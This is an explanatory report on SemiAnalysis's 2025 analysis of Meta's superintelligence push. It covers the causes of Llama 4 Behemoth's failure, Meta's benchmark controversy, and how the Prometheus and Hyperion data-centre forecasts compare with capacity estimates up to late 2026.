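# SemiAnalysis on Meta's 2025 push to build a superintelligence lab

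## What did the report claim, and what was Meta's position when it appeared?

On 11 July 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, published *Meta Superintelligence*, a long article by Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) and two colleagues. They argued that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had almost unlimited money but had fallen behind the leading AI developers because it was short of talent and computing power. Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had come to the same view and was now buying both. He was personally recruiting researchers from rival companies, with pay offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and had replaced Meta's standard data-centre design with one that was faster to build. They also blamed part of Meta's trouble on the text it had used to train its models. They described Meta as "down but not out"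 and thought the plan could work.

Much of the argument concerns quantities of computing power. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations this takes and, more loosely, the hardware a company has available for it. One chip would take far too long, so developers network many thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on a single training job. They usually measure a cluster by the electrical power it can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. According to Gizmodo, most working AI clusters in July 2025 were in the hundreds of megawatts, so a 1 GW cluster would have been clearly larger than most.

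A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and training adjusts it according to how well it did. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis's review of the subject a year later (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), says RL requires tasks, an environment to attempt them in, tools, and a way to check the results. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Patel and colleagues judged Meta "very far behind" on RL.

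### How SemiAnalysis works and what it sells

Dylan Patel, the report's lead author, founded SemiAnalysis. A 2026 profile in The Information called him a hybrid of media, tech and investing, and the firm's products fit that description. SemiAnalysis' *Bridging the gap between business and the world's most important industry* lists a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, consulting work, and data sets on the semiconductor and AI supply chain, which the firm calls industry models and sells to institutions.

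Most of the July 2025 report's claims about buildings draw on one of these data sets. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* describes how analysts follow more than 6,000 data centres from bare land to operation. Property records and permits reveal a project before construction starts. Satellite images then show the grading, the foundations and the steel. Once the building has a roof, the size of its cooling plant and generator yards indicates the capacity it was designed for, and utility filings show when the power is on. The analysts also estimate how many AI chips each company is receiving and how much power those chips need, then compare that with the capacity of its sites.

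Cooling is a good guide to a data center's size because nearly all the electricity that chips draw ends up as heat. The research group Epoch AI does similar work and publishes its results in a free database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify the type of cooling in satellite images, count the units and the fans on each, and use these to estimate how much power the computing equipment can use. SemiAnalysis keeps its own model private and sells it to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so outsiders have to check its capacity figures against a source like Epoch's.

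Patel and colleagues got the internal names of Meta's two largest clusters, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana, from unnamed sources, some of them inside Meta's infrastructure organisation. Zuckerberg confirmed both names by using them in public three days later. PC Gamer's *Meta is expanding its AI capabilities so quickly it's housing data centers* reports that a Meta spokesperson also confirmed to Business Insider that the company was putting some of its hardware in tents. There is much less public evidence for the report's account of why Meta's largest model had failed, since images and permits cannot show why a training run went wrong. The report introduces its list of causes with "we believe" and names no source for it.

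SemiAnalysis makes claims for its own accuracy. In 2026 it wrote that it reviews every site dozens of times a year. It also wrote that its forecast of how much capacity the largest operators would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% over six months. This is evidence that the forecast is stable, but its accuracy depends on how much capacity the operators actually switch on.

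SemiAnalysis also had an ordinary commercial interest in persuading readers that data-centre capacity decides the AI race, because it sells data on that capacity. Many of the report's charts credit the firm's own models, and SemiAnalysis tells readers who want the power of each Meta building by quarter to buy the data set. It lists the buyers as investors, chip and equipment makers, and hyperscalers (the companies that run data centres on the largest scale), a group that includes Meta. According to SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, the firm restricts its staff from trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities and gives no buy or sell ratings. Those rules cover share dealing, not the firm's interest in selling its data.

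The free text of the report breaks off in a section on the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 US tax law, which SemiAnalysis expected to make building data centres cheaper for companies like Meta. The numbers behind its forecast of Meta's spending on generative AI come after that point, for paying subscribers only, so other readers can check only the written claims and the few figures given with them.

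### Meta in the middle of 2025

Meta's finances were strong. Fortune (2025) reported that in the second quarter of 2025 its revenue rose 22% to $47.5 billion, including $46.6 billion from advertising, and its net income rose 36% to $18.3 billion. Meta planned capital spending of $64–72 billion for the year. Fortune put the figure two years earlier at $28 billion.

Meta's weakness was its models. It had made its name in AI with Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their best models but kept the weights private. Kan and colleagues write that the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were each the best open model available when they came out in 2024. That lead did not last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model that set off a panic across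 the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg told investors that month it was "probably too early to really have a strong opinion" on what this meant for Meta.

Llama 4 was Meta's chance to regain the open-weight lead from DeepSeek. In April 2025 the company released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Patel and colleagues judged that by July Meta was trailing DeepSeek among open-weight models, based on their own estimates and data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. SemiAnalysis has given two slightly different accounts of what spurred Meta to act. In 2025 it called the loss of the open-weight lead to DeepSeek "the real wake-up call". A year later Kan and colleagues emphasized the "disastrous" release of Llama 4. The two accounts are broadly compatible,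 since a strong Llama 4 would have won the lead back.

Meta was also behind with consumers, although billions of people used its apps. Its assistant, Meta AI, had 12% of queries and OpenAI's ChatGPT had 71%, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025), a summary of a 17 July interview with the report's co-author Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros.

Zuckerberg responded by starting again with new people. In mid-2025 he reorganised Meta's AI work into a unit named Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers, Says Mark Zuckerberg* that he had hired researchers for it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer after Meta bought 49% of his firm. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software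 platform GitHub, and Daniel Gross, an AI start-up founder, also joined. Zuckerberg said the new lab's job was to develop the next generation of Meta's models. The lab was named after a more distant goal, superintelligence, which Bloomberg described as machines that match or outperform people at many tasks. Most researchers use the word more strictly, for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

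### "AI Incrementalism"

Patel and colleagues attributed Meta's disappointing models, despite the company's wealth, partly to technical problems and partly to its priorities, which they called "AI Incrementalism". Meta, like Google, had used AI mainly to improve what it already had, including recommendations, ad targeting, content tagging and internal tools. OpenAI had to win with its chatbot and Anthropic with its coding models, because neither had another business to fall back on. Meta did, and put most of its capital into that existing business.

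As evidence, they quoted Meta's earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, in which the company said that spending was growing for both generative AI and the core business, "with the majority of overall CapEx supporting the core". (CapEx is capital expenditure, here mostly data centres and servers.) The quotation is accurate, and Meta (2025) said the same in its written results. The finance chief, Susan Li, repeated it when an analyst asked her to confirm it in Meta's *First Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2025).

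Other answers on that call support the authors' reading better than the sentence they chose. Asked how Meta would make money from Llama, Li said selling the model directly was not the focus. Meta would build the technology into five areas: advertising, recommendations and content, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant, and devices such as smart glasses. She expected advertising to benefit first, and the assistant and devices to take longer. Even the chips Meta designed for itself were used first for ranking and recommending content, with generative AI to follow "over time".

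It was a reasonable way to run an advertising company, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it had paid off handsomely. In July 2025, Meta (2025) credited a new AI model for recommending advertisements with about 5% more conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers pay for) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. With advertising revenue of $46.6 billion a quarter, even a 1% gain is worth more than $450 million.

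The earnings call does not show, however, that Meta had underfunded its language models. If the "majority" that went to the core business was just over half of the $64–72 billion, more than $30 billion could still have gone to generative AI, which is more than Meta's entire capital spending in 2023. "Core" spending was also largely spending on AI, of a different kind. Google, which the authors accused of the same habit, had at least what Kan and colleagues call "a brief moment in the spotlight" with Gemini 3 Pro. So the phrase describes Meta's priorities fairly, but it explains only part of Llama 4's failure.

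### The forecasts

The public text contains four claims about the future that later events could bear out or refute:

- **Training compute.** Meta's growth in training compute would "rival even that of" OpenAI, which the authors said was ahead at the time.
- **Ohio.** Prometheus would be a training cluster of 1 GW, made up of several sites on one network.
- **Louisiana.** Hyperion would have over 1.5 GW of power for computing equipment in its first phase and would be the world's largest single campus by the end of 2027.
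- **Reasoning models.** The new employees would "help close the reasoning gap massively".

Only the Louisiana forecast includes both a quantity and a date, and the dates for the others have to come from other sources. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the 17 July interview, Ontiveros expected the Ohio cluster to reach 1 GW by the end of 2026 and said Meta hoped its new team could close the gap in model quality by late 2025.

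Zuckerberg cited the report almost at once. On Monday 14 July he wrote on his social networks that Meta was building several clusters of more than a gigawatt. In the post, as quoted by PC Gamer, he wrote that Prometheus was "coming online in '26" and that Hyperion would be able to grow to 5 GW over several years. He promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars and said that Meta's business could pay for it. He added that, according to SemiAnalysis, Meta was on track to be the first lab with a "supercluster" of more than 1 GW, Deccan Chronicle reported. This claim was useful to him because computing power per researcher was part of his pitch to recruits.

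No such sentence appears in the public text of the July 2025 report. The closest passage is the forecast about Hyperion, which is about the largest single campus, not the first gigawatt, and also mentions OpenAI's "total compute advantage". Zuckerberg may have had the paid part of the report in mind, or the firm's data. Ontiveros made a similar comparison in his interview three days after the post, between 1 GW in Ohio and roughly 880 megawatts for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. SemiAnalysis soon gave the distinction to a site owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 September 2025, calls the site the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in its full title.

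## Why did Llama 4 Behemoth fail, according to the report?

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while the model was still in training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives its size as nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The rest are not used for that token because Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains sets of 16 sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only one or a few of them.

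Meta first used Behemoth to train two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Meta credited this process for the smaller models' quality. It also reported that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science tests, but three months later Patel and colleagues called Behemoth an "epic fail".

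SemiAnalysis blamed Behemoth's failure on two design choices (chunked attention and expert choice routing), the training data, and the way Meta ran its experiments. Outsiders cannot inspect Behemoth, so the closest public evidence is the code and weights of Scout and Maverick.

### Chunked attention

Attention is the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier in the text. At each token, an attention layer scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one, then mixes in information from them according to the scores. A text of n tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to score, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work. At 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 English words, each layer scores about 537 million pairs.

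Chunked attention splits the text into blocks and scores pairs of tokens only within each block. With blocks of 8,192 tokens, the same text makes four blocks of about 33.6 million pairs each, or 134 million in all, a quarter of the number under full attention. The drawback is the loss of context at block boundaries. Token 8,192, the last in its block, can attend to all 8,191 tokens before it, but token 8,193 starts a new block and can attend to no earlier tokens.

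Patel and colleagues thought Meta should have considered a sliding window, which other developers use. With a sliding window, each token attends to itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it, so the window moves with the text and there is no boundary.

| Method | Token pairs per layer in a text of 32,768 tokens | Earlier tokens within reach at token 8,193 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 537 million | 8,192 |
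| Sliding window of 8,192 tokens | 235 million | 8,191 |
| Chunks of 8,192 tokens | 134 million | 0 |

The difference between sliding-window and chunked attention grows when layers are stacked. With sliding windows, each additional layer can carry information up to another 8,191 tokens forward. Chunk boundaries fall in the same places in every chunked layer, so no number of these layers can carry information across them.

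This matters most for reasoning models, whose intermediate steps may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the question takes up the first 500 tokens, a model that has reached token 8,193 can no longer access the question or any of its earlier steps in a chunked layer. Patel and colleagues argued that these blind spots kept Behemoth from learning to reason over long stretches.

Meta did let information cross the chunk boundaries. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts most open-weight models and worked with Meta on the release, described the design the same day. In Scout and Maverick, three of every four layers use chunks of 8,192 tokens, and the fourth uses full attention over the whole text. Hugging Face's technical documentation, *Llama4* (2025), lists 48 layers by default, so 36 are chunked and 12 are global. At 32,768 tokens, this mixture needs about 44% of the token pairs that full attention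 would need in all 48 layers. Once a global layer has brought in information from the start of the text, the chunked layers after it can use it too.

The restriction also applies while the model is writing. vanshils asked about this on Hugging Face in *Does LLama4 have chunked attention in generation phase ?*, and an account belonging to Meta's Llama organisation answered "yes". A chunked layer therefore only has to store results for the current block. For a text of 262,144 tokens, the length on which Meta trained Scout, that cuts the memory needed for stored results to about 27% of what full attention in every layer would take. Meta wanted this reduction because it was advertising a 10-million-token context for Scout.

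There is good evidence that Llama 4 used chunked attention, though the evidence is indirect for Behemoth itself. Meta described the mixture of layers as part of "the Llama 4 architecture", and it would be odd if the largest model in the family lacked it. The evidence that chunking caused the failure is much weaker. Patel and colleagues say the global layers were "not enough" but give no measurement. Confining most layers to nearby text is also common. According to *Three Mistakes Meta Made with Llama4* (Costello, 2025), a post on the blog of the AI company Ceramic, Google's Gemma models use full attention in only about one layer in five. If Meta's version did unusual harm, the fixed boundaries would have to be the reason, but nobody has published a comparison of Llama 4 with and without them.

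Costello's post also shows how outsiders can misdiagnose a model's problems. Three days after the release, he faulted Meta for not adopting a newer form of attention, an omission he thought would leave it with too much to store for each user. The released code shows that he was wrong on that point, though he had admitted that some of his argument was speculative.

Patel and colleagues added that Meta lacked proper tests for long texts and so could not have noticed the problem. Meta did report that Scout could retrieve a fact hidden in a very long text, and measured how well it predicted 10 million tokens of code, but a model can do well at both without being able to reason over a long text. A slightly more relevant test is translation between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, with a grammar book in the prompt. Hugging Face lists Maverick's score for translating into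 Kalamang as 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it, and Scout's as 42.2 and 39.7. Scores for translating into English hardly changed. More text did not help, though chunking is only one possible reason.

### Expert choice routing

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router scores how well each token suits each expert. With T tokens and E experts, the scores fill a table of T rows and E columns. Most developers use token choice, in which the router goes along each row and sends the token to its K highest-scoring experts. In 2022, Zhou, Lei and colleagues at Google introduced expert choice in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. With this method, the router goes down each column and sends the expert the N tokens that score highest for it.

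For expert choice to do the same amount of work as token choice, N has to equal K × T / E. Patel and colleagues gave the example of a training step on 16 texts of 8,192 tokens each, so T is 131,072. With 16 experts and K = 1, the setting in the released Llama 4 models, N is 8,192, and every expert gets exactly that many tokens.

Token choice gives each expert the same number of tokens only on average. If the router sends 20,000 tokens to one expert and 2,000 to another, the chips holding the second expert wait for the first to finish, and the second expert learns from far fewer examples. Zhou and colleagues found that some experts under token choice received 20–40% more tokens than they had room for, and the surplus went unprocessed. Their expert-choice method reached the same accuracy in predicting text in less than half as many training steps, and each step was faster. On 11 language tests,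 their largest expert-choice model averaged 92.6, against 90.3 for the same model with token choice. These gains would appeal to a company about to train a two-trillion-parameter model on tens of thousands of chips.

Expert choice balances the load across experts, but as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) points out, several experts commonly receive the same token while other tokens go to none. Patel and colleagues considered this a flaw that makes a model generalise less well. But when Zhou and colleagues at Google allowed each token at most two experts, average accuracy fell from 84.0 to 83.2. They took this as a sign that harder tokens benefit from extra computation.

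The more serious problem arises when the model generates text. During training, the whole text is present, and whether a token makes an expert's top 8,192 depends partly on the scores of tokens that come after it. Routing therefore leaks a little information about later tokens, and the model may learn to rely on it. That information is unavailable when the model is in use, because it produces one token at a time.

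Each expert also has far fewer tokens to choose from when the model is writing answers. Suppose the system is serving 16 users at once, generating one token for each. T is now 16, so N is 1. Each expert gets one token from a pool of 16, whereas in training it got 8,192 from a pool of 131,072. If two experts both score the same user's token highest, another user's token may get no expert, so the quality of one user's answer depends on what other users are asking. For a single user, the formula gives N = 1/16, which is less than one token.

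Zhou and colleagues acknowledged both problems as limitations and left them for future work. Their 11 tests were all classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The full text is available from the start in such tasks, so good scores did not guarantee that the method would suit a chatbot.

Developers who train with expert choice usually finish with token choice for this reason. According to Patel and colleagues, Behemoth's performance dropped when Meta made that switch partway through training, and it never fully recovered. They judged the result "meaningfully worse" than a model trained with token choice throughout.

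Public evidence for this is thin. PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, an engineering post about running Llama 4 efficiently, confirms that Scout and Maverick use token choice with one routed expert per token. That is consistent with a late switch, but equally consistent with Meta never having used expert choice in those models. Meta's published Llama 4 code includes a comment that one setting determines "how many tokens each expert can choose". This wording describes expert choice, which suggests that Meta's engineers had at least built the method into their software, but it doesn't show what they did with Behemoth.

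The claims about the switch and the drop in performance therefore rest on SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources. The comparison with a model trained entirely on token choice has even less support. A proper comparison would require training a second Behemoth, and SemiAnalysis does not say whether Meta did so or whether the judgement comes from smaller models.

### Training data

Meta trained Llama 3's largest model on about 15 trillion tokens. Patel and colleagues believed that Behemoth needed far more, "3-4x order of magnitude larger". This garbled phrase probably means three to four times as much, or 45–60 trillion tokens. Three to four orders of magnitude would be 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, which is more text than the web contains.

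Even that figure looks too high. Meta said the training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice the amount for Llama 3. Hugging Face put it at up to 40 trillion for Scout and Maverick. By those figures, the training data was two to three times the size of Llama 3's, although Behemoth had not finished training when Meta published its figure.

The report's main criticism is of data quality. Patel and colleagues wrote that during the Behemoth run, Meta switched from public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to pages gathered by its own web crawler. They thought a private crawler was generally the better source, but Meta's team had not tested its cleaning process at this scale and struggled to remove junk and duplicates. The web contains many copied pages, and a model trained on the same page hundreds of times tends to memorise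 it instead of learning something new. Changing the data partway through training also makes it harder to tell whether a change in the model's performance comes from the data or from something else, such as a new routing method.

Meta did not mention the crawler in its April post, so this claim, like the one about the routing switch, depends on SemiAnalysis's sources. Meta did disclose how it filtered data for a later stage, in which a model learns from example answers. It discarded 95% of those examples for Behemoth, compared with about half for the smaller models, to get the quality it needed. Meta therefore had plenty of data that was of little use to its largest model, but this is not evidence of a faulty crawler.

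Patel and colleagues also wrote that Meta, unlike every other leading lab, did not train on YouTube, which Google owns. They especially valued its lecture transcripts, and suggested that without YouTube Meta may have struggled to build a model that handles images and video. That suggestion fits poorly with Scout and Maverick, which both accept images. Meta said it had trained them on video stills, but did not name the source. It is more plausible that missing a large stock of spoken explanations hurt Meta's models, but nobody outside Meta can say how much. Patel and colleagues regarded Meta's investment in Scale AI as a direct response to these data problems.

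### Experiments and benchmark scores

A developer cannot test every idea on a full-size model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens would take roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed Meta reported for its 32,000 chips, this would take about seven weeks without interruption. Researchers therefore test each change on small models first. In an ablation, they train two models that differ in one respect and compare them. They then repeat the comparison at several increasing sizes, a "scaling ladder", to see whether the advantage persists.

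Patel and colleagues wrote that groups within the Llama 4 team favoured competing lines of research, no leader settled which to follow, and some design choices went into the model without proper ablations. If they are right, this is the most important of the four causes, because it would explain how chunked attention and expert choice routing got into the full-size run. It is also the hardest to verify from outside. Meta said that it had a method, MetaP, for setting learning rates and similar hyperparameters on small models and carrying them over to large ones. This is evidence of some care about scaling, but finding a good learning rate does not test whether a model can handle chunk boundaries.

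SemiAnalysis described an episode at OpenAI, again without naming a source, to show that strong labs have trouble here too. While developing GPT-4.5, OpenAI used its private code base as a test, since a model that was better at predicting code it had never seen was presumably generalising better. The results looked promising until staff realised, partway through the run, that parts of the private code had been copied from public sources that were also in the training data, so the model was reproducing code it had memorised. Poor removal of duplicates can spoil a test in this way, so Meta's reported data problems could also have made its experiments misleading.

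Costello had proposed a different scaling failure. He noted that Meta owned at least 100,000 suitable chips but had used only 32,000, and guessed that its engineers had not found an efficient way to spread a mixture-of-experts model over the rest. The chip count comes from Meta. His guess would explain a slow or wasteful run better than it would explain a bad model.

The models that Meta released provide firmer evidence that its evaluation of Llama 4 went wrong. In its announcement, Meta cited a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The announcement disclosed that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score, which was not the version people could download. Independent testers soon ran their own evaluations, and many could not match Meta's results, as Briefly's *Yann LeCun* recounts.

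Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, confirmed part of the suspicion in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. LeCun had reasons to be harsh, since he was leaving to start his own company and has long doubted that language models are the route to advanced AI. Still, he was a senior insider speaking on the record, and SemiAnalysis offered no such source for any of its four causes.

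LeCun's account supports the report's criticism of Meta's testing, but it does not cover Behemoth's design, and it conflicts with the report on one point. He complained that the Llama team ignored new ideas in favour of ones that were "essentially safe and proved", whereas Patel and colleagues described a team that put unproven ideas into its largest model. Both could be true of different parts of the work, since LeCun may have had much more radical ideas in mind than a new routing method.

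The dispute also weakens the best evidence that Behemoth was ever a strong model, since that evidence is Meta's own scores, which no outsider could reproduce. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" by the affair and "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

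## How much computing power did the report foresee, and how much was built?

SemiAnalysis foresaw a 1-gigawatt (GW) cluster in Ohio by the end of 2026 and a larger one in Louisiana a year later. At the end of November 2026, the Ohio cluster, Prometheus, had an estimated 676 megawatts (MW) for its computers, and the Louisiana cluster, Hyperion, had none, according to the entries *Meta Prometheus* and *Meta Hyperion* in Epoch AI's public database. Much larger figures circulate for both sites because Meta and SemiAnalysis often quote capacity that is still under construction or only planned.

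### Tents, leases and gas turbines

Patel and colleagues wrote that xAI's speed had inspired Meta to change how it builds. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI put up its first cluster in Memphis in 122 days. Meta did not replace its decade-old data-centre design with one for AI until 2024. In 2025 it changed course again and began to house chips in large weatherproof tents. The shells go up fast, and in New Albany, Ohio, where workers were clearing land for one group of tents in June 2025, five had roofs by mid-January 2026.

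The power and cooling equipment comes in prefabricated modules, which can be built while workers prepare the site. In return, Meta accepts a smaller safety margin. Patel and colleagues expected Meta to manage its computing jobs closely to use all the available power, and thought it might have to stop some jobs on the hottest summer days.

They also saw no diesel generators at the tents. A conventional data centre has them to keep websites and apps running when the grid fails. A training job can do without them because it saves its progress every few minutes and can resume from the last save, although expensive chips sit idle until the power returns. Meta has since added some protection. Epoch AI noted batteries near one group of tents in March 2026 and, in August, three small diesel generators running at the power plant for another group.

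Meta also leased buildings beside its own. In the second half of 2024, it signed advance leases for more capacity than any other hyperscaler, mostly in Ohio. Leasing lets a company take over projects that others have already started, but the company must pay the landlord's margin and depend on the landlord's schedule. Epoch expects three leased buildings at Prometheus, all developed by Vantage, to open between January and July 2027.

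The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so the energy company Williams began building two 200 MW gas plants on site. The first combines 15 turbines of three types with 15 piston engines. Small machines are easier to get quickly than one big turbine, but they generally burn more gas for the same electricity and need more maintenance.

Meta had cut the time it needed to put up a building, but it could not get electricity as quickly, so the tents had to wait for their gas plants. In May 2026 the six tents beside the southern plant looked structurally complete but were not running. On 31 August infrared drone video showed four of them in operation, with the plant running at about 69% of its capacity. Another 12 tents to the north were finished but not yet connected to their power plants. Epoch expects six of these to wait until mid-2028 for a third gas plant, an estimate it calls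 conservative.

### Prometheus

Analysts measure a data centre's power in two ways. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Total facility power includes cooling and other overheads, and is usually 20–40% higher. The July 2025 report did not specify which measure it used for its 1 GW figure for Prometheus.

The forecast looks too early for both IT power and total power. Epoch's last estimate based on images was 471 MW of IT power, on 31 August 2026. Epoch puts IT power at 676 MW at the end of November, assuming that both gas plants started on schedule. Total power would then be roughly 810–950 MW, and Epoch's building dates imply that total power will pass 1 GW between January and July 2027. IT power would not pass 1 GW until mid-2028.

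According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Prometheus could already have more than 1 GW of total power. Epoch may also be leaving out part of the cluster, because it generally counts buildings as one data centre only if they are within 10 km of each other. Kan and colleagues describe Prometheus as 27 data centres on six campuses, one of them 75–80 km from the rest.

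Epoch AI has also overestimated the cluster's computing capacity. In mid-2026 it put the capacity on 18 May at the equivalent of 680,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It later cut its estimate for that date to 419,000, after classing the unpowered tents as not yet operational.

Meta's statements are compatible with Epoch's numbers but much less precise. In October 2025, Meta vice-president Dan Rabinovitsj told an industry conference that Prometheus was up and running, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). Epoch's estimate for that month is 76 MW. A year later, Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues wrote in *Inside Prometheus* (2026) that the first phase was complete and that Meta had used it to train its Muse models. They put the cluster at "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most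 AI training) and the eventual total at about a million.

Figures for xAI's second Memphis site can be used to convert these GPU counts into power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, 110,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs there have the computing power of 278,000 H100s and need 239 MW, or about 2.2 kW per GB200. At that rate, Prometheus had around 210,000 GPUs in August 2026, and a million GPUs would need about 2.2 GW of IT power, or 2.6–3.1 GW in total.

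That makes it easier to believe one of SemiAnalysis's more surprising claims, from July 2026, when Kan and colleagues wrote that Prometheus had grown from about 1 GW to over 3 GW within two years. The 3 GW must be a planned size, since they also called the cluster "partially operational" and put the part under construction at just under 1 GW. Epoch's projection stops at 1,022 MW in 2028, so most of the million GPUs would have to go into buildings that Epoch does not yet count.

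### Hyperion and the other large sites

Construction at Hyperion has broadly followed the forecast of over 1.5 GW of IT power in the first phase. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues counted 1.5 GW under construction, in three buildings of 400 MW and three of 100 MW. By 19 September, satellite images showed three buildings complete, with their cooling nearly installed, and six more at various stages of construction.

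Hyperion will probably get its electricity later than SemiAnalysis expected. Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, plans to have two gas plants totalling 1,508 MW running beside the campus by the end of 2028. Epoch AI therefore projects 1,117 MW of IT power by then and 2,064 MW a year later, when a third plant should be ready. In November 2025 Epoch had expected the first phase to open in January 2028, earlier than it does now. SemiAnalysis also expected Hyperion to be the world's largest campus by the end of 2027. It might not be, even with 1.5 GW running then, because Epoch expects xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW early that year. The forecast could still come true if Meta finds temporary power and xAI falls behind, but neither looks likely.

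Meta keeps enlarging the project. In July 2026, it raised its planned investment to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*). Epoch estimates that the 2,064 MW version will cost $78.2 billion, including chips.

Meta is also building three sites, in El Paso, Iowa and Indiana, that SemiAnalysis expects to exceed 1 GW each. The Iowa site, where Meta leased 1 GW from a data-centre operator, has moved fastest. It went from bare land in May 2025 to having the full gigawatt under construction by May 2026.

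### Who reached a gigawatt first?

Zuckerberg had said that Meta was on track to have the first gigawatt site, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had one before Meta, at a site it built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 910 MW of IT power there from 23 March 2026. Total power, which Epoch AI uses to date gigawatt sites, would have been about 1.1 GW by then. IT power alone passed 1 GW in October. Both dates are based partly on how long buildings usually take to start running, so they could be off by some months, but no rival was close to 1 GW in March.

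The operating figures for late November 2026, from Epoch AI, put Prometheus fourth:

| Site | Users | Operating IT power | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |

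Ontiveros's forecast of about 880 MW for Stargate was nearly right, but his 1 GW for Meta was too optimistic.

SemiAnalysis was also quick to give the title to Colossus 2, in September 2025. Epoch estimates the site's operating power that month at zero. Musk later announced that the site had reached 1 GW, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images at the time showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Even so, xAI went from clearing land to 946 MW of IT power in under 16 months, a faster pace than that of Meta, which had copied its approach.

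Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks New Carlisle first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

### From power to useful training

A gigawatt of chips spread over several campuses cannot work on one task as efficiently as the same chips in one place, because messages between campuses take longer. Kan and colleagues give a delay of 1–10 microseconds for a message within one of Meta's network regions, a block of GPUs that fits in a single data-centre room. Light takes about 500 microseconds to travel through 100 km of fibre, and no equipment can shorten that.

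The delay matters most in pre-training, the text-prediction stage. Each GPU works out adjustments from its own share of the text, and the GPUs have to combine these before starting the next step. A run has thousands of steps, so the waits add up. In reinforcement learning (RL), separate copies of the model can attempt tasks for minutes before sending back results, so a few milliseconds hardly matter. Kan and colleagues therefore expect Meta to keep pre-training within one region and spread RL across its sites, eventually over campuses up to 2,000 km apart. Lee and colleagues at Meta write that the full million GPUs will work "in lockstep", which is hard to reconcile with that account.

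Hardware faults waste capacity too. When every GPU has to finish before the next step begins, one broken part can stop the whole job. Lee and colleagues report that during the training of Muse Wonder, a model Meta released in October 2026, jobs spent more than 85% of their time on useful work in pre-training and more than 90% in RL. An interruption occurred about once every 47,000 GPU hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the interval to 54,000 GPU hours, or about 32 minutes on a job of that size.

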